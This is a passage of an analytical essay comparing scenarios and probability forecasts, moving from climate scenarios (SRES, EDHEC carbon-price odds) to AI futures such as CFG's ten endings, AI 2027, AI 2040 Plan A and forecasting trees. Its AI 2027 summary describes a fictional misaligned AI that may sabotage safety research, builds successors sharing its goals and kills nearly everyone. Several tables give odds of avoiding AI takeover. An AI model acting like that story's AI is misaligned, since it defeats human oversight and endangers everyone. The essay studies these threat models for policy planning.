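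Suraje Dessai and Mike Hulme titled a 2004 paper *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?* The US review suggests that the answer depends on who is reading. A port manager deciding how high to build a sea wall has no more influence over world emissions than the investor with the warehouse has over AI policy, so she wants scenarios that include whatever policy is likely. She may drop the most extreme emissions paths if she expects public alarm to force governments to act first.

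Treaty negotiators can't drop the high-emissions futures on the grounds that strict policy will probably prevent them. If they did, and then concluded from the remaining futures that strict policy is unnecessary, their conclusion would depend on the policy they had just rejected. The review recommends that negotiators' scenarios cover every level of effort they might plausibly choose, including none.

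The same division applies to AI. An education minister in a small country, deciding what to teach children who will start work in 2040, is like the port manager and should want a probability. Officials in Washington or Beijing weighing a slowdown are like the negotiators.

The reviewers conclude that probabilities make most sense when a scenario is mainly a forecast of one quantity, and least sense when it is a rich story. SRES began as stories, which is why its team avoided probabilities. But it ended up mostly as tables of emissions, and nearly everyone used the tables and ignored the stories. The reviewers think the developers may then have owed readers more guidance on likelihood.

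### Starting from the policy

Lempert and colleagues want to use probabilities for a different purpose. In the usual procedure, which they call predict-then-act, experts agree on the odds of each future, and analysts then rank policies by their expected results. This works for well-understood problems but breaks down under what they call deep uncertainty, when decision-makers don't know, or can't agree on, how the system works, what the odds are, or how to value the outcomes. In such cases, people tend to believe the experts whose odds suit the policy they already favour.

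Their alternative starts with a policy and looks for the futures in which it does badly. Suppose an analyst runs a simulation thousands of times with randomly chosen inputs. Under predict-then-act, she would report the spread of results, weighted by the probability of each input. Under the alternative, she sorts the runs into those where the policy did well and those where it did badly, then works out what the bad ones have in common. Analysts have since developed this into a method called robust decision making.

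The analyst considers probabilities at the end, asking how likely a bad future would have to be before the government should switch policy, rather than how likely it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that preparing for mass layoffs caused by AI costs £1 billion and being caught unprepared costs £10 billion. If preparation prevents the whole loss, it is worth the cost whenever the chance of layoffs is above 10%. An adviser who believes the chance is 20% and one who believes it is 50% can then agree to prepare without settling which estimate is right.

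The minister can avoid judging the odds only when the advisers' estimates fall on the same side of the threshold. If one adviser believes 5% and the other 20%, and the threshold lies between them, the minister still needs a view on the odds. Lempert and colleagues don't claim to have removed judgement. The analyst still chooses the models, the range of inputs and the policies to test, and a critic should ask which ones are missing.

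Any set of scenarios also implies a judgment about likelihood. Developers spend months on each scenario, so they must think it likely enough to be worth the effort. SRES left out disasters, and a reader could easily read that as a forecast that none will happen.

### Odds inside each scenario

Van Vuuren and Riahi describe a way to combine scenarios with probabilities. The analyst writes scenarios for anything that depends on large human choices, and uses probabilities for the rest within each scenario. In their slide, they seem doubtful ("Mmm") that experts can give odds for the arrival of strict climate policy, but say the job is much easier "conditionally".

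They give an example based on the SRES storylines. The researchers first picked the inputs that mattered most to emissions. For each storyline, they then estimated a central value and a range for each input that fitted the story. Population, for example, could vary within A2, but only in ways consistent with that storyline. They ran a computer model of the energy system on 500 random combinations of these inputs and recorded the spread of emissions. Within each storyline, the 90% interval covered about 40% around the central value. The ranges for A1, A2 and B2 overlapped heavily, so someone who knew only the emissions in 2100 often couldn't tell which of these three storylines they came from.

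The result is the invented forecaster's tree with the chance of the milestone on each branch, but without the chance of the branch itself. A minister who can influence which branch happens loses very little, but the education minister can't influence it, so she loses the number she needed.

The uncertainty left without a probability can also be the one that matters most. Van Vuuren and Riahi report a 2013 study of what decides whether the world limits warming to below 2°C. Political delay mattered most, followed by uncertainty about the climate, energy demand and technology. (The study didn't separately assess population or economic growth.) So the compromise gives careful odds for the other three factors but none for political delay.

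### Putting odds on the politics

Researchers at the EDHEC Climate Institute, part of a French business school, have tried to fill in that column. In *How to Assign Probabilities to Climate Scenarios*, Rebonato, Melin and Zhang (2025) argue that investors can't price an asset without probabilities, since a price is an average over possible futures. They add that policymakers need to know which dangers are likely and which are remote.

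Their first method starts from what economists recommend. The social cost of carbon is the monetary harm done by one extra tonne of emissions, and in theory it is the right carbon tax. Rebonato and colleagues took 5,905 estimates from 207 papers. The highest exceeded $100 million a tonne, which would make the tax bill larger than the world economy, so they gave no weight to absurd values and less weight to unrealistic ones. The weighted average was about $157 per tonne of carbon. Permits in existing carbon markets trade at somewhat less than that, but those markets cover only about a fifth of the world's emissions. The researchers averaged the price over all emissions, assumed that the markets will grow to cover 30 or 40% of them, and estimated the real price at $50 to $70. They then scaled down the whole distribution so that its average matched this price.

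The second method ignores the economists and uses only the actual carbon price and the limits on what governments could afford. It chooses the distribution that assumes as little as possible beyond those facts, a technique known as maximum entropy. With either method, the researchers convert carbon prices into speeds of cutting emissions, simulate the economy and the climate at twenty speeds, and average the results.

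The updated paper, *Climate scenarios with probabilities via maximum entropy and indirect elicitation* (Rebonato, Melin and Zhang, 2026), gives a median warming of 2.8 to 2.9°C by 2100, a 35 to 40% chance of more than 3°C, and a very low chance of staying below 1.5°C. It finds that RCP8.5, a very high emissions pathway that later readers often took for the expected future, is unlikely but worth keeping in stress tests.

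Rebonato and colleagues are encouraged that their two methods agree so closely. I think this agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because both methods force the average carbon price to equal today's, and changing that average moves the results noticeably. The number mostly reflects an assumption that politicians will go on ignoring economists as they have for forty years. That assumption is reasonable, and stating it openly is better than leaving readers to make their own. But it is also the kind of claim that Grübler and Nakicenovic said nobody could turn into a frequency. Rebonato and colleagues even hope to be wrong, since their forecast might alarm governments into closing the gap and so prove false.

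They also assigned odds to seven scenarios that the consultancy Oxford Economics sells to businesses.

| Scenario | Emissions in 2050 (billion tonnes of CO₂) | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Climate Catastrophe | 53.5 | 57.5% |
| Climate Distress | 44.1 | 35.0% |
| Baseline | 32.8 | 5.0% |
| Low Demand | 10.9 | 0.1% |
| Net Zero | 1.1 | 1.0% |
| Net Zero Transformation | 0.3 | 1.0% |
| Delayed Transition | −0.3 | 0.4% |

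The 57.5% in this table is the combined weight of the two worst scenarios among seven hand-picked paths, though a journalist could misread it as showing that catastrophe is more likely than not. The seven probabilities have to add up to 100%, and no scenario falls between 11 billion and 33 billion tonnes. Rebonato and colleagues explain that if Oxford Economics had included some intermediate policies, part of the weight on the two worst scenarios would have moved to them. Anyone who wants to put odds on an existing set of AI scenarios will meet the same problem, because the people who write such sets choose scenarios for contrast and leave gaps between them.

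The dispute is still unresolved after twenty-five years. The standard climate scenarios still generally come without probabilities. Investors and regulators are pressing hardest for probabilities and, like the port manager, they mostly have to plan around climate policy that others set.

### Ten endings for AI

*Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), lists the IPCC's climate scenarios, Shell's scenarios and an earlier AI storyline by Daniel Kokotajlo among its models. The CFG team began with 25 factors that could change a big policy decision and cut them to nine that were as independent of one another as possible. The nine include whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold, whether a method exists for keeping very capable systems to their developers' goals, and whether at least 20 countries, including the US and China, sign a binding agreement.

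Each factor was a yes-or-no question, so nine factors allow 2⁹, or 512, combinations. The team threw out the ones it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy and grouped the rest into about ten types. It then revised these with a panel of 20 outside experts, deliberately excluding people from AI companies. The UK government used the same technique, which planners call morphological analysis, for its AI scenarios for 2030.

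CFG simplifies its five scenarios for readers by describing them with two variables, whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor dominates development or several compete. Two variables with two values each give only four combinations, so the nine factors still play a part. Each scenario runs to a turning point in the next few years and then splits in two.

| Scenario | What happens | The two endings |
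|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Progress stalls and AI stays useful but narrow | A bright winter; Decentralised mayhem |
| Big AI | A few firms sell capable agents and control the market | The agent economy; Silicon blackmail |
| Diplomacy | A major AI incident leads governments to slow development | Licensed utopia; Unstable pause |
| Arms race | The US and China launch state-backed AI projects | Hot war; Multipolar world |
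| Take-off | AI automates AI research and soon outpaces human understanding | The cognitive revolution; Loss of control |

CFG considered giving likelihoods but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to understand each future and the decisions that lead there. It thought odds would draw attention to which path was more probable. CFG intended officials to stress-test policies against the scenarios. A law on open models, for example, might look sensible in "A bright winter", where small open systems run harmlessly on phones, but reckless in "Decentralised mayhem", where criminals strip out the safeguards and use the models for hacking.

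The scenarios still depend on judgements about likelihood. The team discarded implausible combinations without saying how unlikely a combination had to be to be dropped. One of its headline findings is that "non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely". It also left out any future in which powerful open models exist without large-scale misuse, explaining that it did so "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse is more relevant to policy. That choice is defensible for a planning exercise, but an official who reads all ten endings and notices that powerful open models always bring disaster would get a false impression of what CFG believes.

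Without probabilities, readers miss that the fastest scenario, Take-off, matched what forecasters expected on one measure. In the methodology, the team estimated how AI would score in each scenario on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research on which a strong human-level solution scores 1. It gave Take-off a score of 1.21 for the end of 2025, which was also the median forecast on Metaculus when the team was writing. One benchmark can't settle which scenario is most likely, but a policymaker would surely have wanted to know about the match.

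Without probabilities, the set also can't show that one scenario has become less likely. In Plateau, progress has flattened by late 2026 because developers have run out of good data and investors have lost interest. But AI kept improving quickly that year, as the FrontierMath scores in Todd's review show. A forecaster with published odds would have had to cut the probability of Plateau in public. CFG's page still gives all five scenarios about equal space, so an official who opens it in December 2026 has to work out alone that one of them has already gone wrong.

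## The case for one detailed story with alternative endings

CFG wrote ten endings so that officials would think about all of them. *AI 2027* instead describes a single course of events, which its team spent more than a year working out because they thought most writing about AI stopped just before the difficult part. Eli Lifland told AXRP that people would say an AI takeover could happen but not work out what it would look like. Such a general warning is hard to disagree with, but it is also hard for officials to prepare for.

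### Writing *AI 2027*

Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024 with some help from Daniel Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen, who had run an AI policy group, joined about six months later. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the story one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which each player pursued the interests of an assigned role. Over 100 people gave feedback, including dozens of specialists in AI governance and dozens in technical AI work.

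The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose rivals are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain's AI gets good enough at coding to speed up AI research, and China steals the model. During 2027, OpenBrain goes from automating coding to superintelligence. Staff then find signs that the AI is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend, and may be sabotaging safety research. After someone leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*, a committee of company and government representatives votes on whether to keep going.

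In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps going. The AI designs successors that share its goals, governments and companies hand it more and more work, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain gives up some of its lead to switch to a safer way of building AI, and the new systems turn out to act in humanity's interest.

Five supplements give the reasoning on timelines, the speed of the final takeoff, computing power, security and the AI's goals. The computing forecast came early, and the team copied its numbers into the story. For the AI's goals, the team listed several hypotheses and used the most likely one, though Lifland recalls giving it only a 10% or 20% chance. The timelines forecast came late. Lifland told AXRP that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have been a lot of work by then, so that supplement mainly explains why the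 team found 2027 plausible.

### What the fork leaves out

The two endings share one timeline. By the time the committee votes, AI has already automated coding and taken over much of the research, so the fork shows uncertainty about the committee's decision but not about dates. Even the slowdown lasts only a few months. A minister who expects these events in 2040 will find no ending that matches. Scott Alexander suggested on Astral Codex Ten that readers think of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", one that moves faster than about four futures in five, but a reader can't tell that from the fork.

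The fork also combines a choice with luck. OpenBrain's managers slow down, and then their new safety method happens to work. Lifland said that all the authors would agree that the people in that ending could not have been confident of success. The team had tried to write a good ending in which the safety problem took more than two or three months to solve, but could not make the geopolitics believable. A minister would probably learn more from that failed attempt than from the happy ending, but it is described in a podcast, not in the scenario.

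Lifland told AXRP that the team included a good ending to show what success would require and which decisions separated it from disaster. The team also worried that a single ending would make them look more certain than they were.

Choosing the most likely event at every step doesn't produce a typical future, either. Lifland gives the example of a 3% chance each month that something very strange happens. A writer who always picks the most likely event would leave it out every month, yet the chance of at least one such event over three years is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about two in three. He thinks the team should probably have included more surprises, although each one would have given critics something to attack.

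### Testing a policy by writing its story

*AI 2027* compares itself to the American military's war games about Taiwan, which nobody expects to predict a war exactly. Writing the whole story also helped the team notice questions they had missed. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* turns this into a test for other people's policy ideas. A policy's supporters should be able to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. If they can't, the policy has a serious problem.

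A government might plan to retrain the people whom AI replaces, because workers displaced by earlier machines found new kinds of jobs. A writer who starts from AI that does all knowledge work has to decide where those people go and, if they move into manual jobs, how soon the AI researchers build robots that can do those jobs too. The slogan "beat China" raises a similar problem. The pseudonymous writer Gwern asks what the United States would do with a one-year lead, since China would start racing to catch up as soon as it saw the result.

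Writing the story also changed the group's own plan. The group wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before AI could outperform the best human programmers. It realised that each country would need to check the other's compliance, and that much of the technology for doing so did not exist. It therefore added, earlier in the story, a crash programme to develop that technology, and moved this work up its list of real policy priorities.

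They also ask at each point whether everyone has already done what best serves their own interests. One reader objected that governments often act on ego or whim. Kokotajlo replied in the comments on the AI Futures Project blog that a plan may depend on a government acting against its interests, but its author should then explain why the government would do so.

The group says that passing the test proves little. It is like the blueprint a builder must submit to bid for a contract, which is required but isn't enough to win. Failing the test can also prove less than it seems to. The group argues that making AI companies legally liable for harm would not help in the world of *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain must either risk losing control of its AI or fall behind China. But it accepts that liability might matter a good deal in a future where criminals misuse AI and the courts still work. So whether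 a policy passes depends on the story, and the choice of story depends on what the writer thinks is likely. Under CFG's approach, officials would test a policy against futures that somebody else had chosen, whereas scenario scrutiny lets the policy's advocate choose. As a safeguard, the group asks how likely the favourable story is and how far the writer had to bend events to reach it.

The AI Futures Project also admits that stories hide how confident the author is, because a sentence like "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI" is awkward in a narrative. The project considers anchoring on one scenario perhaps the biggest risk, and wants policies that would also work in many other plausible worlds.

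### *AI 2040* and its alternatives

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project tested its own advice in a story, *AI 2040: Plan A*. The group recommends that governments adopt Plan A but doesn't expect them to, and the story predicts what would happen if they did. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes how the writers separated recommendation from prediction. They decided that America would make only good choices, but they had every other country follow its own interests, including by trying to thwart America.

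Plan A is therefore a very long conditional forecast. It also answers the question the minister's tree left open, because in its scenario governments cause a slowdown instead of just observing one.

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarises the plot. In 2029 the two powers declare their AI chips, let in each other's inspectors and pause the training of new models. Training resumes in 2030 with nearly all research open to view. They pause again in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and resume development towards superintelligence in 2040.

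The paper contrasts Plan A with other paths Washington could take. In a supplement, Lifland estimates the chance that humanity avoids a takeover by misaligned AI if governments attempt each plan from early 2029. Five authors also estimate how likely each plan is to happen.

| Plan | What happens | Chance of avoiding takeover | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Verified slowdown with China and open research | 72% | 3–15% |
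| B | The US sabotages China's programme and spends the longer lead on safety | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | The US slows its own companies by regulation | 45% | 8–25% |
| C | The leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 40% | 10–20% |
| D | Companies race at nearly full speed | 25% | 25–50% |
| S | Governments halt frontier development for years | No estimate | No separate estimate |

The figure for Plan B assumes physical sabotage as well as cyberattacks. With this table, a minister can calculate things that the story alone doesn't allow. For example, moving ten points of probability from Plan D to Plan A would raise the chance of avoiding takeover by 0.1 × (72 − 25), or almost five points. Lifland is not at all confident in the exact figures but is confident that Plan A is much better than B, C or D. The authors are more sympathetic to Plan S, which they think might even beat Plan A,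 but they expect a total halt to break down eventually, with less safety research done in the meantime.

Recommendation and prediction are distinct in principle, but they become harder to separate in the later years of Plan A, because the scenario needs the American government to keep making good choices until 2040. Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* lists the mixing of realistic prediction with aspiration among the common objections to the scenario. The commentator Séb Krier, whose critique Hamamoto reports, argued that a scenario locks in its assumptions and looks more coherent than it is.

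Detail lets outsiders find weak points, and gives them much more to work with than a bare recommendation to "seek a verifiable agreement". In Plan A, the United States builds new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, so that each could lose its computing power if the deal collapsed. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that this threat is lopsided, because the United States is ahead and could copy out its models and algorithms before anyone destroyed the buildings. The deal would then depend on both governments staying convinced that racing is too dangerous, and a new president might not be. The critique also warns that the plan builds up a huge stock of chips that governments could quickly use to race. In *Plan A*, a post published the day after the scenario, Thomas Larsen (2026) suggested writing a version that limits computing power instead.

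Detail also gives critics easy targets. In the story, the economy grows by about 50% in 2032, which James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute dismissed as close to fantasy. Hamamoto observes that one implausible number makes the rest of the argument look shaky. The case for inspecting data centres hardly depends on the growth rate, but a reader can't easily tell which numbers matter to the plan.

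Larsen complains that rival plans for AI have never been through this process in similar depth. He wants competing stories, including one for Plan S, one that begins with domestic regulation, and one about an international laboratory for frontier AI. *AI 2040* is a small step towards covering more dates, since its default takeoff comes in 2030 instead of 2027. The group has to write another book-length scenario to show uncertainty about timing, whereas a forecaster can draw a curve.

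### Marking the first year

Kokotajlo and colleagues promised in 2025 that concrete predictions would let people check later who had been right. They had some reason for optimism, because in August 2021, before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo had published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a shorter story in which he foresaw models that reason step by step, limits on chip exports and $100 million training runs. He also expected a wave of AI propaganda that never came, as Alexander notes on Astral Codex Ten. The record is impressive for one story, but stories that prove accurate get far more attention than those that don't.

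Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded the new story's predictions for its first year in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026. For each measurable prediction they calculated the pace of progress, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. They had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion, but its valuation hit $500 billion four months later than predicted. Overall, progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July 2026, with more data, the preliminary figure was about 75%.

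In the story, the takeoff runs through 2027, from about 21 to 33 months after publication. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculate that at 65% of the story's pace, it would run from 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. The same calculation at 75% gives August 2027 to the end of 2028. They expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they pushed the 65% range back to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

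So people can check a story, at least in part. But the authors graded their own work, and their choices affected the results. They averaged by category, which gave 58% to 66%. Averaging individual predictions gives 75%, and the median prediction was at 84%, though they think this method is worse. They judged most of the unmeasured predictions to be on pace, but graded somewhat loosely. For example, they had written that coding agents would take instructions through workplace chat apps and make large changes alone. They counted the spirit of this as correct, although few people seemed to use the apps that way.

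A story also can't be given a Brier score, because its authors describe one path without giving its probability. Nor can the marks show whether the team overestimated the speed of progress. If the story was their best guess, they did. If Alexander was right that it was faster than most plausible futures, then progress at 65% to 75% of its pace is about what they should have expected.

The first year was also easier to predict. The scenario's most distinctive claims, about misaligned AI, the theft of a model and the vote, concern events in 2027. One early error matters for the plot. Hamamoto reports that leading laboratories turned out to be zero to two months apart instead of the predicted three to nine. The slowdown ending depends on OpenBrain having a lead it can give up, so a closer race makes that ending harder to reach.

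The result for one measure, the "time horizon", depends on which curve counts as the prediction. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, defines an AI's time horizon as the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a person. Progress on the version the authors used ran at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of their forecasting model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had printed on a graph, which contained an error.

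### The model behind the date

The pseudonymous physicist titotal had questioned that graph in June 2025 in a long critique of the timelines supplement. The supplement forecasts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading company can do, much faster and more cheaply. Its simpler method extends METR's trend.

The forecast gives 45% of the weight to curves in which time horizons grow faster than exponentially. With its central numbers, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings would take a finite amount of time.

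4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon in under four years, wherever it starts. As titotal pointed out, an AI that could manage only a nanosecond of work today would reach an infinite horizon on the same date. He also drew several curves that fit the past data about equally well, and their forecasts for the arrival of superhuman coders ranged from less than a year away to never.

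The AI Futures Project published a full reply, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They liked the demonstration with many curves and admitted that their original case for faster growth was underdeveloped, but they now think they gave such growth too little weight. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon by definition, so the growth of horizons must speed up if such an AI is ever to exist. That is a good reason to expect the curve to bend at some point, but it helps much less in judging whether the bend comes in 2027 or 2040.

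They conceded several errors. Fixing one bug that titotal found pushed back the median for superhuman coders by nine months. All the corrections, including those from another critic, Peter Johnson, moved Lifland's median on this method from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The group paid each critic $500 and called revisions of this size normal in a young field.

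A government should still prepare for something with a 30% chance of happening. But fixing mistakes had moved the median by more than two years, and the story's dates could not change to match. The supplement came late and mostly explained a date the team already had, so titotal's critique did less damage to the plot than to the impression, given by graphs and simulations, that a model had produced the date.

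titotal's deeper complaint was that people were making life decisions on the strength of a shaky model, when they should choose plans that survive extreme uncertainty. Lifland answers with someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot now and pays off over decades. Ignoring AI amounts to assuming it is far away, and avoiding all costly commitments amounts to assuming it may be near. He would rather use a flawed model, adjusted by judgement, than leave the assumption unstated. Both sides want robust plans, and the group adds that those plans must hold up if AI arrives soon.

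### Fiction with graphs

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called AI 2027 "a work of fiction, not a work of science" in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*. He thought it relied on thriller writing to persuade readers and skipped the mechanisms. One AI system gives way to a better one, with little explanation of how anybody built it. He also objected that it gave no odds for other scenarios.

To show how unlikely the story was, Marcus supposed that it needed eight things to happen, each with a 5% chance, and multiplied them to get about 4 in 100 billion. The result is so small mainly because he assumed, for simplicity, that the eight were independent. If the first has a 5% chance but each of the others has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the combined chance is about 1 in 2,500, ten million times higher. Events in a technological race are surely linked in this way. His own account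 also implies that a late breakthrough would delay the story rather than make it impossible.

Marcus expected agents like the story's first one to remain unreliable demos for years. But by September 2025 Anthropic's coding agent was generating revenue at a rate of over $500 million a year, according to figures Lifland and Kokotajlo cite. His complaint that the story doesn't give odds holds up better.

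Kokotajlo wrote on the AI Futures Project blog that it was getting hard to call the subject science fiction "with a straight face", now that the largest technology companies say they will build superintelligence and the most-cited AI scientists warn that it could kill everyone. He added that the team had always published probability distributions, with medians later than 2027. This is a fair defence of taking superintelligence seriously, but it doesn't show that this story deserved more attention than others.

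Marcus also feared that the story would speed up the race it warned against by helping AI companies raise money and alarming hawks in Washington and Beijing. He wanted someone to consider working with China. Fifteen months after *AI 2027*, the group centred its next story on cooperation with China and put the odds of each alternative in a supplement.

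## The case for a tree of conditional forecasts

*AI 2040* presents its scenario in one document and its probabilities in another. Six years earlier, Scoblic and Tetlock (2020) argued in the *Foreign Affairs* essay *A Better Crystal Ball* that governments should combine scenarios with probability forecasts. Anyone who recommends sanctions or a tax cut is already forecasting the policy's effects, and scenario planners and forecasters each provide half of what that person needs.

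### Scenarios for the questions, forecasters for the odds

Scenario planning grew out of attempts to plan for nuclear war. Analysts at RAND first tried to calculate a nuclear strategy the way wartime researchers had calculated bombing tactics. The plan their model produced was to send ageing turboprop bombers, without bombs, to swamp Soviet air defences, because America lacked the material to arm them. Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND, turned to imagined wars instead. He called them "ersatz experience", a substitute for the missing history of such wars.

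Scoblic and Tetlock illustrate the drawback with RAND's four scenarios for China in 2050, in which the country dominates the world, leads its own region and others, stagnates or implodes. These scenarios cover such a wide range that officials can hardly choose a strategy without knowing which is more likely.

Forecasters can give odds only on questions that pass what Scoblic and Tetlock call the clairvoyance test, meaning that an all-knowing seer could answer without asking what the question means. "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes, but "Will I fall in love?" fails. "Will China threaten American interests?" also fails, though it is what a president wants to know. Even on precise questions, the best forecasters' accuracy falls towards that of random guessing when the event is three to five years away.

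They propose writing a cluster of short-term questions for each scenario, whose answers would show whether the world is heading there. For the scenario of a dominant China, they suggested asking whether Beijing would control Itu Aba, an island held by Taiwan, at the end of 2020, whether the Chinese economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023, and when China's state broadcaster would overtake Voice of America among African viewers. If the probability for the island rose from 10% to 20%, the US Navy would want to know, but the rise would be only weak evidence about 2050. If the probabilities for the whole cluster rose together, Washington should reconsider its strategy.

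American intelligence agencies had used lists of warning signs since the early 1960s, such as troop manoeuvres that might precede a Soviet attack. Scoblic and Tetlock think forecasting questions improve on these lists, because a precise question settles how many troops count as a large manoeuvre, and a varied set of questions keeps analysts from reading too much into one event. The forecast odds can also change before any of the events happens.

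A scenario alone doesn't tell officials how likely an event is, as Covid showed. In September 2019, the US Naval War College ran a game about a respiratory epidemic spreading through cities. According to Lawfare, the players learned a lot about how decisions get made in an outbreak, but the game gave officials no probabilities they could act on. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington soon tried combining scenarios with forecasts. CSET's *Future Indices* describes Foretell, a pilot project in which a crowd made forecasts on specific near-term questions that bore on larger scenarios.

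Sarma and colleagues make a similar recommendation for AI. They complained that officials can learn little from a bare 20% forecast about whether acting would change it, and they want forecasters to ask how AI timelines would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic choices. They add that agencies seldom plan this way unless senior officials direct them to.

### How the Forecasting Research Institute grew its trees

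Scoblic and Tetlock left open how to find the questions whose answers matter most. Tetlock and others at the Forecasting Research Institute worked on this problem between May 2022 and October 2023. For this project, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts, most of whom worked on AI risk, and three superforecasters. The "ultimate question" was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as the world's population falling below 5,000 with AI as a direct cause.

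Each interview lasted about an hour, and interviewees learned the method in ten minutes. They gave their probability of extinction, then named an event in the next few years that would change it substantially. The event had to have at least a 10% chance of happening, so that nobody could pick the most frightening thing imaginable. The interviewer asked for the probability of extinction if that event occurred, then moved to a later date and asked for another event. The first interviews used 2030, 2050 and 2070. Experts who expected fast progress found those dates too late, so the team let people choose their own. The team offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the best questions.

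Staff then turned the answers into 75 questions with precise rules for settling them. For example, one expert worried that AI systems might shut people out of public life. The resulting question was whether, by 2030, such systems would freeze the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year, keep at least 5% of its adults from voting in a national election, or do one of several similar things.

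Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions, and the team then cut the list. The superforecasters spent around 20 minutes on each remaining question. Eleven experts, who had less time, each answered three or six questions chosen at random.

### What a question is worth

The team scored questions by their value of information, meaning how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their view of the ultimate question. A question scores low if the event would cause a huge update but is very unlikely, or if the event is likely but would change nobody's mind.

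The calculation uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no event with probability p,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The value of a nearer event C is the forecaster's current uncertainty about the ultimate question U, minus the average uncertainty about U that would remain after learning whether C happened. Entropy measures this uncertainty. It is 1 at 50% and zero when the forecaster is certain.

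Value = H(P(U)) − [P(C) × H(P(U | C)) + P(not C) × H(P(U | not C))]

Dividing the expected drop in entropy by H(P(U)) gives the share of the uncertainty that the answer would remove. In the minister's tree from the first section, the 50% forecast has an entropy of 1. There is a 20% chance of learning that governments have agreed a slowdown, which would lower the forecast to 10%, with an entropy of 0.47, and an 80% chance of learning that they haven't, which would raise it to 60%, with an entropy of 0.97. The weighted average is 0.87, so learning whether governments have agreed a slowdown would remove about 13% of the uncertainty.

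McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on Metaculus and Manifold, a prediction market. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. These are some of the superforecasters' average scores.

| Question | Source | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the response fails to reduce the risk, by 2050 | Interviews | 6.34% |
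| AI systems shut many people out of money, voting or the internet, by 2030 | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | Interviews | 1.68% |
| AI passes a Turing test set up for a well-known bet, by 2030 | Platform | 0.27% |
| AI reaches parity with human intelligence, by 2040 | Platform | 0.14% |

Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025). Among questions due later, the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant.

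One superforecaster accounted for most of the 3.55% in the second row. This person gave AI systems a 0.5% chance of shutting people out on that scale, but would have raised the chance of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if that happened. Half of this person's total extinction risk came from that event, so the question removed 25% of the uncertainty. The other seven answers must have averaged about 0.5%. Without the outlier, the ninefold advantage would shrink to about sixfold.

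The design of the comparison also favours the interviews, because platforms choose questions that people enjoy forecasting, while the Institute was looking for informative ones. The scores come from eight people's predictions of how they would change their own minds, which nobody can check until the questions start to settle in 2030. The result is encouraging evidence that experts can produce better questions when someone asks them properly, but it is very weak as a ranking of AI warning signs, and McCaslin and colleagues warn readers not to use it that way. When they added two randomly chosen questions from the bottom half of the first round, one came second among the experts' questions for 2030.

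The two groups would also change their estimates in opposite directions if, by 2070, the world still lacked an AGI that performs well on tests of alignment. The experts, whose average estimate of extinction risk was about 17%, would raise it by half, presumably because they pictured an AGI with the wrong goals. The superforecasters would slightly lower theirs, which was 0.25%. McCaslin and colleagues suspect that the superforecasters took the lack of an aligned AGI to mean that nobody had built an AGI at all. A minister who saw only the two overall estimates would learn that the groups disagreed but would miss this reason for it.

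### What came after the study

In August 2024, Metaculus opened some of the questions to its users (lbiii, 2024, *Conditional Trees for AI Risk*). On one of the nearer-term questions, the superforecasters gave a 33% chance, and the experts 17%, that deep learning revenue would keep doubling every two years until 2030. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic alone has since passed $100 billion a year, so both probabilities now look low. By the superforecasters' estimates, continued doubling until 2030 would make extinction about two and a half times as likely.

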